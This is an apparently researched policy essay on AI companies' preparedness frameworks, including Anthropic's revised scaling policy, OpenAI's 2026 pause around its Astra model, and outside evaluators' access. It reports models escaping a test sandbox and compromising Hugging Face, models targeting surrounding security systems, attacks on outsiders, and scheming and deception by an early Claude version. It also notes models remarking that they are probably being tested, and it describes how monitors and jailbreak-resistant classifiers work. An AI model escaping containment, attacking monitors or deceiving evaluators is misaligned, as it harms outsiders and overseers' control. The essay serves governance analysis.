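Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and the software company Cohere lowest, with 8%. For the last column, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and averaged them. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 75% and 10% while another scored 10% and 50%. Their averages would be 42.5% and 30%, but the combined figure would be 62.5%. The actual combined figure is 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already put in writing.

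The largest gap is in governance, even though companies can copy arrangements that other industries have used for decades. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so there is no good example to copy on that point.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks themselves, against a deliberately ambitious standard, so an overall score of 18% does not mean that a framework prevents 18% of the danger or that a company does 18% of what it should. A company can do better or worse than its score suggests. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in its framework to publish test results but released Grok 4 without the report that would normally contain them. Meta scored 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind,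 because it made more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. Reviewers may disagree about borderline scores, which is one reason Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780. They work at SaferAI, and they disclose that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores predate the frameworks that Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in 2026.

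So OpenAI's framework can be among the best in the industry without guaranteeing anything. Together, the two studies show that someone outside the company can't use the framework to predict what OpenAI will do with a model like Heron, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. They don't show that OpenAI's protections are weak. Stelling and colleagues suggest that current frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account.

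### The case for discretion and the case for fixed rules

Companies have good reasons to want flexibility. Google DeepMind says it can't always know in advance which protections will suit models more capable than today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's experience supports this. Under the first version of its framework, staff judged protections partly by adding them to a model and running the capability tests again. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed, because a model that refuses every dangerous request will score poorly on the tests, but a user who gets around the refusals can still use all of its abilities. If OpenAI had been bound to its original rule, it would have had to keep using a misleading test.

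A precise rule can also lead people to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Heron's testers control how hard they work to draw out its abilities. If 20 successes will trigger months of extra work, a team that has reached 19 has a reason to stop looking for better tools. Someone allowed to use their own judgment could notice that Heron had nearly solved several more exercises and call for protections anyway.

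All this assumes that the person with discretion will use it to be more careful. But the decision usually comes shortly before a launch, when the pressure to go ahead is strongest. On the night before the Challenger launch, the people in the meeting shifted the burden of proof onto the engineers informally, by no longer applying the normal rule. A written rule might have given the engineers something to cite.

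Fixed rules also help when developers compete, because a company may be willing to wait if it can see that its rivals are waiting too. Rivals can check a promise not to release any model that succeeds in more than half of a standard set of exercises, at least if an outsider runs them, but nobody can check a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Discretion also makes it harder to tell whether a company's decisions are changing because it has learned something or because its standards are gradually slipping, since there is no fixed rule to compare each decision with.

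The two arguments apply to different parts of a framework. Tests and technical protections go out of date quickly, and the people who understand them best should be free to change them. The burden of proof, the identity of the decision-maker and the duty to explain exceptions don't depend much on how models work, so there is less reason to leave them open to change. OpenAI already names the decision-maker. It also sometimes treats a model as above a threshold when tests can't rule that out, and it could commit to always doing so.

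A company could also stop itself from changing a rule to suit a particular model. It might allow revisions at any time but apply them only to models it hasn't yet tested. OpenAI could then raise the indicative threshold for its hacking exercises from 50% to 60% if it found that they had become too easy, but the old threshold would still apply to Heron, with its 16 successes. An urgent exception might sometimes be justified, for example if the exercises contained a serious error. For the rule to bind the chief executive, the exception would need approval from someone the chief executive couldn't remove from their job.

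## Two tests in 2026: Anthropic's promise to pause and OpenAI's slowdown

A preparedness framework matters most when following it would put a company behind its rivals. Two developers faced that prospect in 2026. In February, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause that it had never had to keep. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training while it built stronger protections, partly because of an upcoming model named Astra.

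### The promise and its escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger protections. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet provide the protections they required.

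Under Anthropic's plan, staff would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests had a sixfold safety margin, so a model that passed one should not become dangerous before the next. If a test gave a warning and the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was a false alarm. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

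Anthropic allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, it might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. In a footnote, the company ruled out using other companies' dangerous language models to justify its own, because that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic widened this escape clause in the policy's second version. Under the May 2025 text, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, because the risk Anthropic added would then be small. This was close to the excuse Anthropic had ruled out in 2023.

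OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions.

| | What a rival must have done | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Made a global catastrophe imminent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or come close to it | Lower the protections it requires | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
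| OpenAI, 2025 | Developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing | Go ahead without the protections it recommends for the industry | Publish its reasoning, with approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case rests largely on marginal risk |

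Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what rivals' models already pose, while absolute risk is the whole danger it poses. Suppose a terrorist group needs one unprotected model to plan an attack. The yearly chance of an attack is 1% if no such model is available, 5% if there is one, 5.2% if there are two and 5.4% if there are three. Once one developer has released an unprotected model, a second that does so adds only 0.2 percentage points and can truthfully call its marginal risk small. After a third has followed, a developer that restored its protections alone would cut the risk only from 5.4% to 5.2%. If all three restored them, the risk would fall to 1%.

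OpenAI's conditions would not necessarily prevent this. Each developer could argue that 0.2 points is not a meaningful increase. A company that only has to stay more protective than a careless rival can also become quite careless.

Marginal reasoning is also much weaker for accidents, but neither company limited its clause to misuse. If a company's own model breaks out of a test and attacks someone, a rival's poor protections don't make that attack any less harmful.

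### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated the protections it would provide whatever its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It kept the protections already in force, but turned stronger future ones, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations and dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

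Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He says he had wanted the policies to make companies build protections sooner and to give governments something to copy, and that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

Karnofsky's most practical objection was that Anthropic couldn't meet its own future requirements. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood that the policy would then require security that could withstand state-backed thieves. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security standard "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought Anthropic could comply only by stopping development,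 perhaps for years, or slowing it almost to a stop.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But these tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. Karnofsky expected this uncertainty to last a long time. If Anthropic paused before it was resolved, he thought, outsiders would treat the pause as a false alarm and some rivals would see it as an opportunity.

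Karnofsky's most revealing reason was the pressure the policy put on Anthropic's own judgment. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have forced a very damaging slowdown. He reported feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the protections were on track, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions. His testimony is good evidence that the pressure existed, because it is unflattering to his employer, but it can't show whether the pressure changed any result.

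On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be sure. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold, and with it the duty to explain how the company had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. The test results probably didn't prompt the rewrite, because Karnofsky had been arguing for one for a year. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold. Still, the timing invites suspicion, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company planned a change or made it because a rule was about to become hard to follow.

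Anthropic could have relieved the pressure Karnofsky described either by letting someone else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold or by removing the consequences of crossing it. It removed the consequences, which made it easier for staff to be candid but gave them less power to stop anything through their reports.

### What the policy achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy worked is Anthropic's protection against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Such people try to get around a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are carefully worded requests. Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have been as well protected without something very much like the policy.

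Much of the work was organisational. Engineers had to run the classifiers inside the company's products without making those products slow or expensive. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies selling Claude on their own platforms followed the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate, and the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated them. Anthropic also published a report on the protections, and staff who later considered weakening one often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

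The results for security were more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to spend more on preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model. Karnofsky worries that this drew attention away from duller work that would have made the whole company more secure. Some employees also thought they had to stop technically skilled colleagues with legitimate access from stealing the weights, while others thought the goal was much lower. Anthropic settled this in May 2025, the month it activated the protections, by excluding such insiders from the standard. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from many people misusing an unguarded model, not from a few employees stealing one.

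Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much the threat of a pause contributed to all this. Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from having a public goal, since missing it would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders. He compares a realistic goal to a runner's personal record, which motivates the runner more than a world record would. So the new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't promise to meet.

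There is little evidence yet on whether the Roadmap works as well. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping user data for longer might improve its protections. Neither goal required it to delay a model. A better test would be a goal that the company could meet only by missing a launch date.

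### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and the July 2026 version of its policy keeps some promises that depend on what its rivals do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
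| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, for reasons that probably include automated research. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July, it decided that the standard would not be met if AI research tools only kept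 progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

Anthropic's promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which models of racing developers suggest is the most dangerous situation. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable AI models, but only two of the rivals have excellent protections. Anthropic has no clear lead, and because of the third rival it can't show that every competitor is careful. So it hasn't promised to delay.

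The promise to match careful competitors is what a developer in a stag hunt should offer, since waiting is its best choice as long as the others wait too. But the promise takes effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals' protections, which Karnofsky admits is very hard to get, especially for models that companies use only internally. Without a reliable way to check, the promise may never apply, even if every company would be willing to wait if the others did.

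### A broken promise or an honest correction

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking such a promise would attract public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report admitting high risk would draw much less attention. They also worried that competitors would weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

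They became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its models, including internal ones. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. But they noted that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that it could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

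In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but accused it of breaking commitments that people had relied on. The old clause allowed Anthropic to follow a reckless rival across a threshold, while the new policy allows it to cross first.

Mowshowitz's evidence comes mainly from what employees had told outsiders. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Karnofsky accepts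 that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression than it should have.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so it didn't technically break its promise. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because other people act on it. They might join the company or decide not to campaign against it, and a rival might be more willing to wait. If the company and its critics both knew that it would revise the promise rather than keep it, nobody had reason to act on it. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for having made the promise. His view seems the most reasonable, and it implies a problem that the new policy can't fix, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on trust between companies, and its rivals now have less reason to trust those promises.

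The reversal supports the premise that rivals punish delay, but only indirectly, because Anthropic acted on the expectation of being punished before any rival had done so. It more strongly supports the premise that danger is hard to measure, since much of the case for dropping the promise was that tests had been inconclusive. It also shows how much a framework depends on the company that writes it, as Anthropic's executives proposed the change and its board approved it. The protections against biological weapons are evidence that frameworks have some use. But Anthropic considered the burden of those protections reasonable, and it gave up the requirement that it expected to be very burdensome.

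### How OpenAI slowed work on Astra

OpenAI's slowdown began with an accident. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models had escaped from their sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

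Immediately afterwards, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Astra had played no part in the breach, but on the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests and expert reviews, OpenAI staff concluded that they could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security standards, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model.

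By 18 August, OpenAI had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. It had also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring overhead is about 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored.

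OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The evidence was strong. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws during training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In tests with experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

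OpenAI judged that its protections were good enough for a release. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone. Its other protections include classifiers and the power to restrict accounts.

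OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. In a simulation of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol, running without production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and OpenAI called it its most aligned model so far, meaning the most likely to behave as intended. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra tried to attack outsiders in more than four times as many runs as Sol. Astra may have learned to avoid that particular shortcut without becoming equally careful elsewhere, or it may have attacked because it detected that the UK scenarios were simulated. In either case, OpenAI's results gave less assurance than they seemed to.

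OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely, with extra monitoring that could stop a task in progress. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to defenders approved through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company warned that its protections would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It said only that the release would come "soon". By early December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available to the public, less than four months after the first warning about the model.

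### What caused the slowdown

If the framework caused OpenAI to slow down, that would be strong evidence against the claim that frameworks change nothing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slower development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at the Critical level. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the breach had made them more urgent. But OpenAI's own accounts suggest that different measures had different causes.

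| Measure | What prompted it, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Stopping research models from running code or using tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The breach, in the September account; the breach, Astra and rapid research progress, in the August account |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security standards | The finding about Astra |
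| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The finding about Astra |
| Holding back the largest planned run | The breach and Astra, along with a wish for more evidence of alignment |
| Restricting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | The Critical capability |

The framework probably had little to do with the first measure. Its requirements depend on what a model can do, not on whether it has just broken into another company. Any developer would have had strong reasons to cut the connection after a break-in, including the risk of lawsuits or another break-in. The same reasons could explain the two-week pause.

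The framework better explains what happened after 6 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical level years before a model came near it, so staff had a name for what they found and a rule to apply. They didn't wait for proof, and the company announced the finding within a day. Without the definition, Astra's results might have looked like another improvement over Sol.

Anthropic and Meta offer a rough comparison. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that both had reported similar incidents, but neither announced a similar pause in training. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking ability, so a model as good at hacking as Astra would not have triggered a requirement on that ground alone. Williams and Freund observe that the company had earlier listed cyber operations as something to assess, though not as a formal category, and removed the references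 to it in February. The companies' different responses are consistent with OpenAI's framework having made a difference, but their circumstances also differed, since Anthropic's incidents happened in an outside partner's tests, while OpenAI had to repair its own research systems.

Outside pressure may also have contributed. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July after the breach, according to Rep. Lieu's office in *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks*. Employees across the industry had just called for tools to pace AI development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that it could restrain itself before someone else restrained it. But nobody has published evidence that the government demanded the delay, and a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

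It therefore seems that the breach caused most of the immediate stoppage and the framework caused most of the extra restrictions on Astra. Both probably contributed to the hold on the largest run. With only one of them, OpenAI would still have slowed down, but by less.

The framework's guideline at the Critical level is to halt development, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It let projects continue if they already met the stricter standards, and it restarted its largest run four days before it formally declared the model Critical. By then the safeguards were in place, and the declaration required much less sacrifice. This fits Karnofsky's worry that companies will hesitate to declare a threshold crossed while doing so requires large sacrifices. But that worry does not fully explain OpenAI's behavior, because the company had made real sacrifices on 7 August when it was only possible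 that the model was Critical.

### The length of the delay and what rivals did

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but outsiders can't calculate the total. The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks, and the hold on the largest run lasted longer, probably several weeks. Some smaller experiments were still waiting in September. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before the slowdown, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with the eventual one. Part of the delay would also have been spent on ordinary testing.

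A two-week pause sets a company back much less than the pause Anthropic feared. At the doubling rate METR measured, if OpenAI stopped completely for two weeks, a rival that kept going would increase the length of task its models could complete by about 9%. Over six months, that length would more than triple. OpenAI continued other work during its pause, so it probably lost less than 9%.

OpenAI's competitors didn't follow. The day after OpenAI announced the pause, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic was less confident by September, when it concluded that its models had acted recklessly in incidents of its own. Both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first or delaying them, but neither was stopping. There is no public sign that any rival sped up to take advantage of OpenAI's pause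 or slowed down because of it. The chief executives who endorsed a slowdown in September meant one that everyone would undertake together.

The pause did OpenAI no obvious lasting harm either. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis still ranked GPT-6.2 Astra among the top two models on its index. This weakens the premise that a company that delays loses ground to its rivals, at least for delays of a few weeks. The pause also weakens Karnofsky's case. He wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like these. OpenAI came closer to doing so than he had expected, though he could fairly reply that two weeks is not significant and that OpenAI paused more because a company was hacked than because of a policy.

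The case is consistent with the premise that a developer bears only part of the harm. OpenAI acted fastest on a danger that had already exposed it to blame and that lay in its own computer systems. We know less about what it would have done about an equally large risk that fell entirely on strangers. The case also shows that danger is difficult to measure, since OpenAI had left the models unmonitored after underestimating what they could do.

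The claim that safeguards weaken together when they matter most holds up less well, because OpenAI tightened its monitoring, security and training during the most dangerous period it had yet acknowledged, while its competitors carried on. But it did so after a model had broken into another company, and the safeguards still depended on OpenAI throughout. The company wrote the new requirements, judged that it had met them and restarted its largest run without needing anyone else's agreement.

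## What external evaluators can see, say and change

An external evaluator has no promotion or bonus to lose by calling a model dangerous. But the developer usually decides whether the evaluator gets access, what it sees and how much of its work it can publish.

Outside evaluators do three jobs. One might test Heron, for example by setting it hacking exercises. Another might check whether the evidence in the company's written safety case supports the conclusion that Heron is safe. An auditor might check only whether the company followed its own rules, such as a rule to finish testing before release. A company with weak rules could pass this audit and still release a dangerous model, and failing it wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous.

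| | Access it needs | Time it takes | Freedom to publish | If the evaluator objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Versions of the model, preferably including one that rarely refuses | Days to weeks | Often subject to the company's approval | The company decides whether to release |
| Reviewing a risk report | The full report, the evidence behind it and staff who answer questions | Weeks to months | Ranges from a company veto to limited redaction | The company may correct the report |
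| Auditing compliance | Internal records and staff | Depends on the rules | Anthropic's policy does not promise publication | Anthropic's policy states no consequence |

### Testers with days and testers with months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had about six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up tests that staff already know how to run, but it helps much less with finding dangers nobody has thought of yet. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model that spring, wrote that it had worked in a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort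 might have drawn better performance from the model.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive the people they work for, has raised the clearest public objection to a release. In 2025 it examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice when it released the finished model. The company said it had since largely fixed the problem, and its own tests supported this, but it did not publish a second assessment by Apollo. The objection probably did some good, since Anthropic released a different version, but Anthropic alone judged whether it had dealt with it.

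Apollo also lacked time. It received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, so Apollo thought it could learn little without many more experiments. It gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule. An evaluator that can't reach a conclusion in time therefore has about as much influence on the release date as one that finds nothing wrong.

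UK AISI has government funding and staff with security clearances, but it has relied on voluntary agreements with developers. It describes itself as a second check, not a regulator, and leaves release decisions to the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the institute models that rarely refuse and unreleased versions of its protections against biological misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses they described. After models acted against real outsiders in the institute's 2026 cybersecurity tests, the institute published its own account on 4 August, eleven weeks before Anthropic published a detailed assessment. This shows considerable freedom to publish, especially as the report was embarrassing for the institute too.

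Evaluators can also test a company's protections. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Companies have good reason to welcome this work, because it gives them specific faults to repair and seldom threatens a launch.

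### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

To judge the argument in a risk report, a reviewer needs to see the evidence that the company left out of the public version. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models might take on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) did a similar review for Opus 4.6 in March, and Anthropic revised its report during the review.

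A third review, which METR published in May 2026, covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

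Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure gave no chance of correction to anyone who had misread the question and answered too low, because Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers.

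METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's report did not establish this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It was persuaded largely by its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. The evidence from those months of use was not available before the release, when the decision mattered most.

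The review began on 6 March, and METR published it nine weeks later, on 8 May. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and recommended larger surveys with more neutral wording and finer answer choices. These improvements are worthwhile, but none of them affected whether Anthropic should have released the model.

The terms of METR's work have changed quickly.

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | Redactions |
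|---|---|---|---|
| R&D review, May 2026 | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | Could redact or veto | None |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | The internal report only | Could redact or veto | None |
| R&D assessment, November 2026 | A private report and extensive internal data | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

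In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change any conclusions.

The November assessment went much deeper, but the public saw much less of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore tell which kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence contains.

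The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. No outsider could have worked this out from the public report. However, METR's finding came nearly three months after Anthropic's report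 and almost four months after the date it concerned.

### When Anthropic must seek outside review

All these reviews were voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has applied since July, requires outside review of a risk report only when two conditions are both met. The report must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded is highly capable, and the public version must leave out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. Only Anthropic's own conclusion can satisfy the first condition, but the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second is met.

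In August Anthropic concluded that its models were not yet highly capable, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet that standard. Because private estimates of the speedup are so close to two, a small change in judgment could decide whether the company has to seek a review. Williams and Freund criticised these narrow conditions in February's version of the policy. In April Anthropic partly met this objection by letting the Trust request a review at any time, without having to show that a model is highly capable. Such a review still depends on the Trust choosing to request it.

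Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. The policy sets three tests:

- They must have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities and tendencies, including the ways such tests can mislead.
- They must have reasons to be candid. A team whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies would not qualify.
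- The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither must the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation, and none of these people may be a relative, partner or housemate of anyone at Anthropic.

Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, redacting only what the law or its legal rights require. It then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR took 39 days even to draft its R&D review, so 30 days is tight for a single organisation, though Anthropic may divide the report among several. The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

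However, Anthropic does not have to wait for the reviewers' comments. It says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later. Under the current rules, the reviewers could receive the report a week after the board reads it. If they disagree with Anthropic's decision, the policy does not require Anthropic to change it or publish a reply.

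The policy also provides for something closer to an audit. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. This review could establish that the company published its risk reports on time and sent them to the right people, but by design it would not address whether the reports' conclusions were sound.

### Six evaluators inside the company

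Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would get access much like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the number at six. They have company laptops and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up its veto. It can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are considerably better than the veto that applied in May.

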